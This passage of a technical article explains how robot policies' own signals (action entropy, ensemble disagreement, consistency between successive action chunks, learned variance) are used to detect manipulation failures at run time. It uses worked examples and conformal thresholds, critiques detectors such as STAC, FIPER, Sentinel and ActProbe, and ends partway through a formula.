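# Using a Robot Policy's Own Signals to Judge Its Behaviour: Action Uncertainty, Ensemble Disagreement and Learned Reachability

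## What these signals are and what kind of verdict they can give

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements of an arm, a gripper or a mobile base. Most such policies learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements. The resulting policies can work well in the laboratory but fail easily outside it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists changes in an object's shape, the lighting and the wording of the instruction among the things that disrupt current policies, in ways their designers may not be able to foresee.

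Someone or something therefore has to judge what the robot is doing, preferably before it fails. A person can watch, a programmer can write a rule for what counts as success, or a second neural network can score the video. The option that usually takes the least extra effort is to use numbers that the robot's own models already compute: how widely the policy's possible actions spread, how far several models disagree, and whether, according to a learned value, the robot can still avoid failure. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, calls a judge of this sort a model-intrinsic verifier. Such a verifier relies on a quantity computed by the robot's own policy or learned world model, without an independent judge. That quantity is called a model-intrinsic signal.

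### How a policy produces actions

The largest robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained on images and text and then trained on robot demonstrations. Some of them, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, output a movement as a string of discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words. Each token stands for a small range of motion, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities provide a measure of uncertainty, usually their entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely.

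Other policies output continuous movements and have no such table of probabilities. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced one widely used design, in which the network starts from random noise and refines it, step by step, into a sequence of actions. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) gives the training objective in compact form:

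$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(a^k, k, s) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $a^k$ is a demonstrated action sequence with noise $\epsilon$ added at level $k$, $s$ is the robot's current state, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise so that a sampler can remove it. This design is useful because it can handle conflicting demonstrations. If half the demonstrators steered left around a box and half steered right, a network trained to output the average would steer the robot into the box. A diffusion policy can represent both routes and output one of them.

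Flow matching, the method behind the VLAs π0 and π0.5, also turns noise into actions, but along a straighter path. In the notation of *LM-X* (2026), $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$ describes a line from pure noise $\epsilon$ at $\tau = 0$ to the demonstrated actions $A$ at $\tau = 1$. The network learns the velocity along that line, $A - \epsilon$. At run time, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocity in small steps.

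With either method, different starting noise gives different actions from the same camera image. To estimate the policy's uncertainty, an engineer has to draw a batch of samples and measure their spread. Computing the probability of a single sample directly is hard, as Agia explains for diffusion policies, because it would require summing over all the intermediate denoising steps.

Most of these policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in each call. The robot executes the beginning of the chunk, takes a new image and calls the policy again. In the experiments of *FailureSpot* (2026), π0 outputs 50 actions at a time and π0-FAST, a token-based variant, outputs 10. With both, the robot executes the first five before replanning. Two successive π0 calls therefore overlap for 45 time steps, and comparing their actions for those steps gives another signal that needs no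 outside judge.

### How a world model predicts what comes next

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, which a policy need not do. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an encoder and a predictor. The encoder condenses the history of observations and actions into a latent state $z_t$, a compact internal representation. The predictor takes $z_t$ and a candidate action $a_t$ and gives a probability distribution over the next latent state, $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$. The same distribution can also cover the robot's next observation, a reward, a safety cost and events such as the end of the task, though many models predict only some of these. Feeding each predicted latent state back into the predictor lets the model predict several steps ahead without moving the robot, but errors can build up.

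The latent state is a summary that keeps whatever helps with the training objective, so it can omit information that matters for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something that determines which action is safe. They give the hypothetical case of a robot approaching an obstacle that has dropped out of view. If the latent state has lost the obstacle's position, the model may predict a clear path, and any signal computed from that prediction will reflect the same mistake.

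### From a signal to a verdict

A signal is a number, and it becomes a verdict only when someone attaches a decision to it. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for VLAs, separates these steps. At each time step $t$, it computes a failure score $s_t$, compares it with a threshold $\delta_t$, and raises a flag if the score is higher. The robot then aborts the task or a human takes over. Separating the steps helps locate the fault when a detector does not work. The score may fail to distinguish good rollouts from bad ones (a rollout is one complete recorded attempt at a task), the threshold may be set wrongly, or the flag may come too late for the human to do anything.

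Four verdicts recur in the literature. One is the alarm during a rollout, described above. It needs a score that is higher in failing rollouts than in successful ones, and a threshold between the two.

A robot can also use a signal to choose among candidate actions. MG-Select, one of the systems Wan and colleagues cover, samples several action chunks from a token-based VLA, measures how much their token probabilities change when the robot's state and the instruction are masked, and executes the chunk that depends most on those inputs. This requires no threshold, because the signal only has to rank the candidates correctly, and the ranking can be correct even when every score is far too optimistic.

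In training, the signal can serve as a penalty. MOPO, an algorithm that trains policies on rollouts simulated by an ensemble of learned dynamics models, penalises predictions for which the ensemble's uncertainty is high. The signal's magnitude then matters as well as how it ranks predictions, because the policy can exploit the models' errors if the penalty is too small and stays within the behaviour in the recorded data if it is too large.

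Lastly, a signal can override the policy. Nakamura and colleagues built a safety filter that computes a reachability value over a world model's predictions. The sign of this value separates states in which the robot can still avoid failure from states in which it cannot. When the policy's action would lead to a low value, the filter replaces it with a safer one. Overriding is the most demanding use of a signal because the robot acts on it at once. The value must be accurate near the boundary between the two kinds of state, where there may be few training examples of either, and a good replacement action must be available. An override at the wrong moment can spoil a rollout that was going well, whereas a false alarm from a monitor only pauses the robot.

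### Two kinds of uncertainty, and unfamiliar inputs

Wide spread in a policy's actions has two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread that remains even with unlimited data. For example, a robot can grasp a two-handled pot by either handle, however many demonstrations it has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant data, as when a robot that has only handled opaque cups meets a glass one. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to worry, but a single policy's samples mix the two. *LM-X* makes this point about flow-matching policies, where diverse samples may reflect several valid ways of doing the task or control that is locally unpredictable. It trains the policy to output a variance along with each velocity, but states that this variance does not isolate epistemic uncertainty either.

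Several models make a separation possible, at least on paper. If $m$ denotes one of several copies of a policy, each trained separately, the total variance of an action $a$ splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \mathbb{E}_m[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid m)] + \mathrm{Var}_m(\mathbb{E}[a \mid m])$$

The first term is the average spread of answers within a single copy, and it roughly tracks aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, the ensemble disagreement, is the spread between the copies' average answers, and it roughly tracks epistemic uncertainty.

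Suppose five copies control the pot-grasping robot, and each sends half its samples 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right. Every copy's samples have a mean of zero and a variance of 100 cm². The copies agree exactly, so the disagreement term is zero and all the spread is aleatoric. With the glass cup, each copy outputs a tight cluster with a variance of 1 cm², but the clusters are centred at −8, −3, 0, 4 and 7 cm, so the disagreement term is 27.6 cm². A single copy would show only the 1 cm² variance, which would make the policy look certain.

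The split is only as reliable as the ensemble, because copies trained on the same data can make the same mistake and therefore agree. Ensembles also take more resources, and *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes them as often impractical for large VLAs.

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data the model was trained on, as when a robot that learned in a bright laboratory works in a dim kitchen. A policy can still succeed on such inputs. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, Agia changed the box's size beyond anything in the demonstrations, and the policy succeeded in 41 percent of rollouts. Three detectors that scored how far the robot's observations were from familiar ones flagged every rollout, including the successful ones.

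High variance can mislead in a similar way. On a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place by any of several routes, Agia found that the variance of the policy's samples was a poor failure detector because it was high in both successful and failed rollouts. Distance from familiar observations worked well on the same task. Agia attributes this to unfamiliarity happening to coincide with failure there, which an engineer could not have known in advance.

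### False alarms and AUROC

The false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which the detector raises an alarm. If a robot completes 200 deliveries and the detector raises an alarm during 10 of them, the rate is 5 percent. Agia counts a whole rollout as a false alarm if the warning goes off at even one time step, so a long rollout gives a noisy score many chances to cross the threshold. A rate per time step would be far lower for the same detector.

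AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with 0.5 for chance. Suppose three failed grasps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two successful ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Doubling every score would not change it. AUROC shows whether a signal contains information about failure, but a detector with an excellent AUROC can still have a threshold so low that it stops every rollout. *FailureSpot* reports AUROC both over whole rollouts and over single time steps, since a detector may pick out the rollouts that fail and still be wrong about when the trouble starts.

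### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

A model-intrinsic signal has no natural scale for choosing the threshold. The standard method is conformal prediction, which uses cases held out of training to set the threshold so that a chosen error rate holds on later cases of the same kind. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a version for detecting outliers that needs only normal examples. This suits robotics, where people are reluctant to collect failures on purpose.

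The recipe goes as follows. Run the robot until there are $n$ successful held-out rollouts. Reduce each to one number, the highest score it reached at any time step, since that is the number that decides whether an alarm would have gone off. Sort the numbers. For a false-alarm target $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 100 rollouts and a target of 5 percent, $101 \times 0.95 = 95.95$, which rounds up to 96. The threshold is the 96th smallest score, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a new rollout's score exceeds it.

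The threshold is the 96th smallest score rather than the 95th because the calculation must count the next successful rollout along with the other 100. If the new rollout comes from the same pool, it is equally likely to land at any of the 101 positions in the sorted order. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) identifies this uniform rank as the property on which the method depends. The new rollout exceeds the 96th smallest of the old scores only if it lands in one of the top five positions, which has a chance of 5/101, or 4.95 percent. With the 95th score as the threshold, there would be six such positions and a chance of 5.94 percent, above the 5 percent target. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that leaving out the "+1" may still give a good estimate with a great deal of data, but loses the exact guarantee for a finite sample.

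The argument assumes only that held-out and later rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same pool, so their order carries no information. It holds for any policy, task or distribution of scores. The assumption easily fails for robots, for example when an engineer calibrates in the morning and the robot works in evening light, or when the robot receives a task that was not in the calibration set. Retraining the policy also breaks it, because a changed policy produces different rollouts. *SAFECAST* (2026) focuses on failure detection under such shifts.

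Even under exchangeability, the 5 percent false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, and the threshold from any particular set has its own true rate. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for this variation. With 100 rollouts and a 5 percent target, the true rate falls between about 2 and 9 percent nine times in ten. They suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which would take a lot of robot time. Agia used 50 rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for the real-robot task, with the threshold at the 95th percentile in both cases. A 5 percent bound needs at least 19 rollouts. With only ten, the threshold would have to be the 11th smallest score, which does not exist.

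The false alarm rate is also an average over tasks. A robot that opens drawers in one rollout out of twenty could meet a 5 percent target exactly while raising a false alarm in every one of those rollouts and in no others.

The more serious gap is that this recipe puts no limit on missed failures. If a random number generator replaced the signal, the bound on false alarms would still hold, but the monitor would flag about 5 percent of failures, the same rate as for successes. How many failures a detector catches depends entirely on the signal. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which introduced the Sentinel monitor, acknowledges that its approach has no formal guarantee of detecting failures. Agia, its lead author, adds in his dissertation that such a guarantee would require calibrating on failed rollouts as well as successful ones.

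The recipe above uses a constant threshold. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does too, because its rollouts differ too much in length for a threshold that changes over time. *FailureSpot* and *SAFECAST* let the threshold vary during a rollout.

### Credibility against availability

The survey by Wan and colleagues compares kinds of judges on two properties, availability and credibility. Availability covers how few resources a verdict takes, how early it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much a high score reveals about the task. The survey sorts judges into people, written rules and formal proofs, separately trained or pretrained networks, and model-intrinsic signals, and argues that credibility falls as availability rises. It rates model-intrinsic signals as the most available but the least directly related to the task, which gives a reason to use other judges even when they take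 more resources.

The low credibility may arise because the evidence about a mistake comes from the same network that made it. If a policy has learned to put cups on the wrong shelf, its actions will be tightly clustered and the scene will be familiar, so every reading will look healthy. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a world model's value as evidence when used as an evaluator depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system being evaluated.

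The survey's thesis is an interpretation of about 150 works, not a measurement. No study in the survey ran all four kinds of judge on the same rollouts, and neither property has a numerical scale, although the survey proposes nine metrics for testing verifiers. Some of its own material fits the trade-off poorly. In simulation, for example, a rule that checks whether the block is in the bowl takes almost no compute and uses the true state of the world, so it does well on both properties. The trade-off is more convincing for physical robots, where the block's position is itself an estimate.

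The category also includes systems that don't strictly fit its definition. The survey classifies *SAFE* as a model-intrinsic verifier, though SAFE's score comes from a small predictor trained on rollouts labelled as successes or failures. The survey classifies Sentinel the same way, though half of it is a separate vision-language model that processes the video. Good results from these systems are therefore weak evidence that signals read straight from a policy work well.

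Some of these signals take a lot of compute. *VLA-FAIL* compared its method with detectors that measure the spread or consistency of a policy's actions, or the policy's training loss. It drew 32 samples for each detector and had to run them on replays of recorded rollouts because they were too slow to keep up with the robot.

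## Measuring uncertainty in a policy's own actions

Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug, and an engineer draws 20 samples from its policy for the same camera image. Ten samples grasp the mug from the left and ten from the right. With one bin for each side, the entropy is

$$-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 = 1 \text{ bit},$$

and both grasps work. On another day the camera has shifted slightly, and all 20 samples agree on a grasp 3 cm to the side of the mug. The entropy is zero, and the gripper closes on air. A monitor with a threshold of half a bit would stop the robot when either grasp was fine and stay silent when every sample was bad.

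An uncertainty measure based on the policy's samples raises an alarm when the policy has a legitimate choice of actions because it responds to aleatoric uncertainty. It misses confident mistakes because all the samples share the network's error, so drawing 200 samples instead of 20 would not help.

Entropy is most useful for detecting when the policy has no clear plan. If the 20 samples land in 20 different bins, the entropy is $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, and few of those grasps can be good. A threshold of 2 bits would flag this scatter but not the left-or-right choice. No entropy threshold, however low, would flag the grasp that is 3 cm off.

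### Token probabilities

An engineer can measure the action uncertainty of a token-based VLA without drawing samples, because the policy already computes the necessary probabilities in order to act. OpenVLA describes each action with seven numbers, six for the motion of the hand and one for the gripper, and picks each number from 256 bins. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* computes a separate entropy for each of the seven numbers at every time step, ranging from 0 to 8 bits. This takes no extra network calls and very little arithmetic.

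An even simpler score is the negative log-probability of the chosen token, which *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses as a baseline. It does not depend on how the remaining probability is distributed. If the chosen token has probability 0.5, the score is 1 bit whether the other half is on one token or spread evenly over the other 255. The entropy is 1 bit in the first case and about 5 bits in the second. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) also adapts DeepGini, a score from neural network testing that equals $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. Like entropy, DeepGini uses the whole distribution.

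*INSIGHT* (2025), a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, adds a score intended to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It treats the network's raw outputs, before they become probabilities, as amounts of evidence. Two tokens with strong and equal evidence indicate aleatoric uncertainty, and weak evidence for every token indicates epistemic uncertainty. This separation depends on the raw outputs being smaller in unfamiliar situations, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

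All these scores treat the bins as unordered labels. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two bins has 1 bit of entropy whether the bins are neighbours or at opposite ends of the range, though the difference between neighbouring bins might have no noticeable effect on the robot's motion. The scores also depend on how the policy generates tokens. OpenVLA picks the seven numbers one after another, each conditional on those before it. If the number for sideways motion determines whether the hand goes left or right, the other six may have almost no entropy left. The mug choice then contributes 1 bit in one dimension but an average of only 0.14 bits over all seven.

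### Entropy over sampled action chunks

For diffusion and flow-matching policies, an engineer has to estimate the entropy from samples. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, introduced a score for this called action-chunk entropy. For each decision, the policy generates $B$ chunks of $H$ actions from the same observation. The method converts each action into a position of the robot's hand, divides space into cells, and counts how many of the $B$ positions for future step $i$ fall in each cell $c$. With $p_c^i$ as that count divided by $B$, the score is

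$$s = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\sum_c p_c^i\log_2 p_c^i.$$

In the mug example, suppose a chunk has eight steps and the left and right paths separate after two. The first two steps add 0 bits and the other six add 1 bit each, so the score is 6.

Computing entropy separately for each future step keeps the number of samples needed manageable. A single histogram over whole chunks would have so many cells that nearly every sample would occupy its own, and the entropy would be close to its maximum whatever the policy did. With $B$ samples, the maximum per step is $\log_2 B$, which is 5 bits for 32 samples and 8 bits for 256, so changing the number of samples requires recalibrating the threshold.

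The case for using entropy instead of variance is that variance depends on how far apart the options are. If the two grasps lie 8 cm apart, an even split has a variance of 16 cm². At 30 cm apart, the variance is 225 cm². The entropy is 1 bit in both cases. Using entropy therefore makes a legitimate choice less likely to trigger an alarm, but false alarms can still happen because a task with more valid options has higher entropy than a task with one.

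Römer and colleagues drew between 30 and 256 action chunks per decision. On two of their tasks, they drew 256 chunks with 100 denoising steps each, which requires 25,600 evaluations of the denoising network, compared with 100 for the policy alone. A desktop GPU can run these in parallel, but they caution that a mobile robot with less computing power may struggle.

### Comparing successive chunks

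The overlap between successive chunks provides another measure. STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency, is the half of the Sentinel monitor that uses the policy's own outputs. At each decision, it draws a batch of chunks and keeps the part that covers the same future time steps as the previous batch. It then measures the distance between the two batches. One of the distances that *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* tests is the maximum mean discrepancy, whose squared form is

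$$D = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are samples from the earlier batch, $y$ and $y'$ are from the later one, and $\kappa$ is a similarity measure, close to 1 for nearly identical motions and close to 0 for very different ones.

For the mug, if both batches split evenly between left and right, each term is 0.5 before the last one is doubled, so $D = 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$. The policy could go either way, but its plan is stable, so STAC does not react. If the whole batch points left at one decision and right at the next, $D = 1 + 1 - 0 = 2$. A robot that keeps switching like this will probably hit the mug or stall in front of it. Comparing single samples would not separate these cases, because two draws from an unchanged even split disagree half the time.

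When the hand starts moving left, the samples go from an even split to all left, and the score rises to $D = 0.5 + 1 - 1 = 0.5$ even though nothing has gone wrong. Römer and colleagues criticise STAC for this reason and found that it did poorly on tasks with many valid options. For the grasp that is 3 cm off, $D$ is zero at every decision.

STAC needs as many samples as action-chunk entropy does, and it also needs consecutive chunks to overlap. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 32 samples per decision on several VLAs. STAC detected 90 percent of the failures of π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. On RoboCasa's simulated kitchen tasks it detected 6 percent, because the policy there executed each chunk to the end before planning again, so the chunks didn't overlap.

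### Requiring two signals or accepting either

Römer and colleagues combined action-chunk entropy with a measure of how unfamiliar the scene is, in a monitor called FIPER. They measure unfamiliarity with random network distillation. A small network $g$ has fixed random weights, and a second network $f$ learns to reproduce the output of $g$ on observations $O$ from successful rollouts, after the policy's own image encoder has processed them. The score is the remaining error, $\lVert f(O) - g(O)\rVert$. Since $g$ is arbitrary, $f$ can match it only on observations similar to its training data, so the error tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones.

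FIPER adds up each of its two scores over recent decisions and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. It requires both because successful rollouts can also contain unfamiliar scenes or widely spread actions, but the two together are more suspicious. This also keeps the false-alarm guarantee, because the combined test cannot raise an alarm more often than either test alone.

The tests covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped block into place) and two on real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair to a table). To provoke failures, the researchers changed, for example, the size of the blocks and the starting position of the rope. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Chance performance is 0.5. FIPER reached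 0.78 on average and raised its correct alarms after 30 percent of the maximum rollout length. STAC reached 0.68, action-chunk entropy alone 0.74 and unfamiliarity alone 0.67.

The evidence that adding unfamiliarity to entropy improves accuracy is weaker than these averages suggest. On the three simulated tasks, which had 1,500 test rollouts in total, the accuracies of FIPER and entropy alone are within 0.01 of each other. Nearly all of the average gain comes from two tasks with only 20 test rollouts each. Adding unfamiliarity raised accuracy from 0.82 to 0.85 on the rope task and from 0.80 to 0.96 on the chair task.

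The threshold matters at least as much. The setting behind FIPER's headline result treats each time step separately and does not carry the conformal guarantee. It caught 91 percent of failures but also flagged 35 percent of successful rollouts. A constant conformal threshold reduced false alarms to 13 percent, but detection fell to 59 percent. Letting either signal trigger the alarm under the first, more sensitive setting caught every failure but flagged 95 percent of successful rollouts.

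Requiring both signals reduces false alarms on legitimate choices, but it also misses more confident mistakes. FIPER cannot raise an alarm while the action entropy stays low, however strange the scene looks. Its high detection rate suggests that such failures were uncommon in its tests, or that its threshold was sensitive enough to catch small rises in entropy.

Sentinel instead stops the robot when either of its two detectors raises an alarm. One detector is STAC, and the other is a vision-language model used to detect failures in which the policy behaves consistently but makes no progress. The vision-language model receives the task description, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* reports that STAC detected 99 percent of failures in the box-closing task when they were mostly erratic,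 with false alarms in 6 percent of successful rollouts. On simulated tasks chosen to produce consistent failures, it detected only 44 percent. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93 percent, with a 7 percent increase in the false alarm rate.

The vision-language model could not replace STAC. It caught 77 percent of the erratic box-closing failures, and GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer in 2024, too long to prevent a collision. Given a single image instead of a video, the model flagged every rollout, including the successful ones. In a real-robot test with ten failed and ten successful attempts at pushing a chair, STAC caught eight failures, the vision-language model nine and the combination all ten, with one false alarm. Sentinel therefore uses a model outside the policy to catch confident mistakes. That model makes its own errors, and its false alarms can add to STAC's,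 so two detectors with false alarm rates of 5 percent each could together reach 10 percent.

### Uncertainty from a single pass

Several methods try to get the same information without a batch of samples. For flow-matching policies, Rao and colleagues use the path from noise to action, which the policy computes anyway. In the notation used earlier for flow matching, the ideal velocity at a partly denoised action $A^\tau$ is

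$$v(A^\tau,\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A \mid A^\tau] - A^\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

It points from the current position to the average of all the actions that could still result. If only one action is possible, that average never moves, and the path is a straight line at constant speed. If several are possible, the average shifts during denoising and the path bends.

The mug example illustrates this on a single axis, with the left grasp at −1 and the right grasp at +1. Suppose the noise starts at 0.5. At first both grasps are equally likely, so their average is 0 and the velocity is −0.5, to the left. As denoising proceeds, the right grasp becomes more likely because it is nearer, the average moves towards +1, and the path turns back to the right. If the policy had learned only the right grasp, the velocity would have been +0.5 throughout.

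The proxy, which Rao and colleagues call denoising acceleration, adds up the changes in velocity over the first $p$ denoising steps and divides by the average speed:

$$\text{accel}_p = \frac{p\sum_{t=1}^{p-1}\lVert v_t - v_{t-1}\rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{p-1}\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

The proxy needs only one sample, with no training or extra network calls. Its expected value provably grows in proportion to the variance of the actions when that variance is small, its shape is fixed and the learned velocities are exact. Real policies only approximate these conditions, so the proxy was also compared with the measured spread of resampled chunks. The rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It was usually higher when the last denoising steps, where the division by $1-\tau$ magnifies small errors, were left out.

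The proxy detected failures about as well as methods that need more work. With a target false alarm rate of 10 percent, it caught an average of 66 percent of failures across four VLAs on LIBERO and RoboCasa, though its results ranged from 40 to 87 percent. SAFE, which learns from the policy's hidden states, caught 68 percent, STAC 60 percent, and FIPER and action-chunk entropy 55 percent each. To imitate realistic limits on data and sampling, the comparison restricted SAFE to 32 labelled rollouts and the sampling methods to 32 samples.

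The failures the proxy missed fit the mug example. In one rollout, the robot turned on the wrong stove burner while the denoising path stayed nearly straight. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the vision-language part of the model misinterpreting the instruction before the action generator ran. The proxy also missed failures in precise tasks, such as pressing a small microwave button, where a harmful deviation was no larger than ordinary noise. Many false alarms came from rollouts in which the robot dropped an object or paused and then recovered. The simulator counts these as successes, though an operator might want to know about them.

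*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two even simpler quantities and works with any policy whose output commands are available. One is the mean squared difference between two successive chunks over the steps where they overlap. The other is the size of the current chunk, $\lVert a_t\rVert_2$, since large corrections often come before a failure. Neither requires sampling more than the one chunk the policy already outputs at each call. A single sample can differ from the last one for harmless reasons, so instead of thresholding these numbers directly, the method trains a small recurrent network on labelled rollouts to learn which patterns lead to failure. The network has about 24,000 parameters and adds about 3 milliseconds per call.

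Huang and colleagues claim that ActProbe raises alarms before a failure becomes visible. Their main evidence is its AUROC computed from the first quarter of each rollout. On tasks absent from the detector's training data, ActProbe scored between 0.71 and 0.76 across four policies, on average 0.09 higher than the variant of SAFE that they treat as the strongest baseline. Its advantage is less consistent on tasks in the training data. It scored 0.76 against SAFE's 0.81 with OpenVLA, and 0.70 against 0.75 with π0.5 on short kitchen tasks.

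The early measurement may also be flawed, because failed rollouts usually run until the time limit, so a quarter of a failed rollout lasts longer than a quarter of a successful one. ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input and takes the highest score so far, and both could help it identify failures by their length. The results show that action commands contain useful information, but comparing all rollouts after the same number of seconds would give better evidence of early warning.

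*LM-X* builds the uncertainty estimate into the policy. Its action generator outputs a mean velocity $\bar v$ and a log-variance $\rho$ for each element of the chunk, and learns both by minimising

$$\tfrac12 e^{-\rho}(\bar v-u)^2 + \tfrac12\rho,$$

where $u$ is the correct velocity. A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term. If the squared error in some situation averages 4, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance is also 4, so the network learns to predict the size of its own errors. The method then carries these variances through the denoising steps to obtain one for the final action. This takes a single denoising path, with additional calculations at each step to estimate how earlier uncertainty changes the later velocity.

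Pretraining on more than 20,000 hours of robot data increased *LM-X*'s average failure-warning lead time from 0.93 to 1.54 seconds and its average precision in identifying actions with large errors from 0.49 to 0.59. These comparisons measure the benefit of pretraining, so they do not show whether a learned variance gives earlier warnings than sampling would. The pretraining took 20 days on 64 GPUs, so the signal takes little compute only for someone who already has the model. The learned variance can also rise when there are several good actions. Early in denoising, the noise does not yet determine whether the mug grasp will come from the left or the right, so the error in predicting the velocity is large even when both grasps are good. Distinguishing this from variance caused by gaps in what the policy has learned would take more than one version of the policy, for instance copies with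 slightly perturbed weights.

"Early" has different meanings in these results. Rao and colleagues measure lead time from the alarm to the end of the failed rollout, which is usually the time limit. In one of their examples, a pitcher slipped from the gripper at about the 21st chunk, and the alarm came several chunks later. That alarm still has a long lead time by their measure, because it came well before the time limit.

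### Combining readings over a rollout

Every method above produces a reading at each decision, so the user has to choose how many readings, over what period, justify an alarm. This choice can matter more than the choice of signal.

Manipulation often fails in a brief moment, such as a missed grasp, and averaging uncertainty over a long rollout hides it. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* calls this the averaging trap. Taking the maximum instead can cause false alarms, because successful rollouts also contain short spikes in uncertainty during ordinary contact with objects.

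Suppose a failed rollout of 300 steps has an entropy of 0.5 bits, except for 40 steps at 2 bits while the robot fumbles with a lid. A successful rollout stays at 0.8 bits, except for one step at 4 bits. The averages are 0.70 for the failure and 0.81 for the success, and the maxima are 2 and 4, so the success looks riskier by both measures. The highest average over any 60 consecutive steps is 1.5 for the failure and 0.85 for the success, so by this measure the failure correctly looks riskier.

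The paper tested this windowed maximum with OpenVLA on four sets of LIBERO tasks. They test spatial relations, object types, goals and, in LIBERO-10, longer tasks with several stages. It then added two refinements. One gives different weight to entropy at moments when the commanded motion reverses direction. The other tunes the window, the reversal weight and the importance of each action dimension on labelled rollouts. The AUROC values on held-out rollouts were:

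| Task set | Average over rollout | Highest window average | With reversal weighting | With tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.936 |
| Object | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.793 |
| Goal | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.811 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.738 | 0.838 |

On the long tasks, the plain average was slightly worse than chance. Three measures that emphasise extreme values, including the overall maximum, generally did worse than the average. The window accounts for most of the improvement on all four sets, though tuning added another 0.10 on the long tasks. Settings tuned only on the spatial tasks also worked well on the other sets, scoring 0.780 on objects, 0.819 on goals and 0.715 on the long tasks.

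The explanation for the reversal weighting is weaker. The paper argues that rapid reversals signal instability, so entropy should count more when they occur. But on the object and goal tasks, tuning set the weight for those moments almost as low as possible, which means entropy during steady motion was more informative. A high AUROC also did not always lead to good decisions. On the object tasks, the tuned method classified 69 percent of rollouts correctly, but OpenVLA succeeded in 68 percent of its attempts, so always predicting success would have done about as well.

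The best window probably depends on how a task fails. For LIBERO-10 it was 50 to 90 steps, or 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, roughly the duration of a single movement such as a grasp. *AdaNav* (2025) found that when robots navigate by following instructions, failed episodes have high entropy for long periods, while short spikes are common in successful episodes too. A navigating robot can wander for a long time before it fails, so averaging over its history loses less information than it does in manipulation.

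STAC originally used a running total over the whole rollout, which lets a slight but persistent inconsistency build up. However, the total also grows with time. For π0.5 on LIBERO, Rao and colleagues found that successful rollouts lasted 15.5 chunks on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of 28, 30 or 52. An uninformative signal that added 1 at every chunk would therefore separate most successes from failures, but only after the successful rollouts had ended. Römer and colleagues found that running totals could increase accuracy while making detection much slower, and they attribute the gain in accuracy mainly to rollout length.

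This may explain part of a large disagreement over STAC's accuracy. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* reports a balanced accuracy above 0.90 on the T-block task with a running total. Using rollouts from that work, Römer and colleagues obtained 0.71 with a window of 15 decisions, which they chose using a measure that rewards early alarms. FIPER's own windows were longer, at 25 and 50 decisions. The chair rollouts lasted at most 22 decisions, so FIPER's windows were also running totals on that task, where it had its best result.

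Rao and colleagues use a compromise called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which is a running total that drains when readings are normal:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \mu_0 - k)$$

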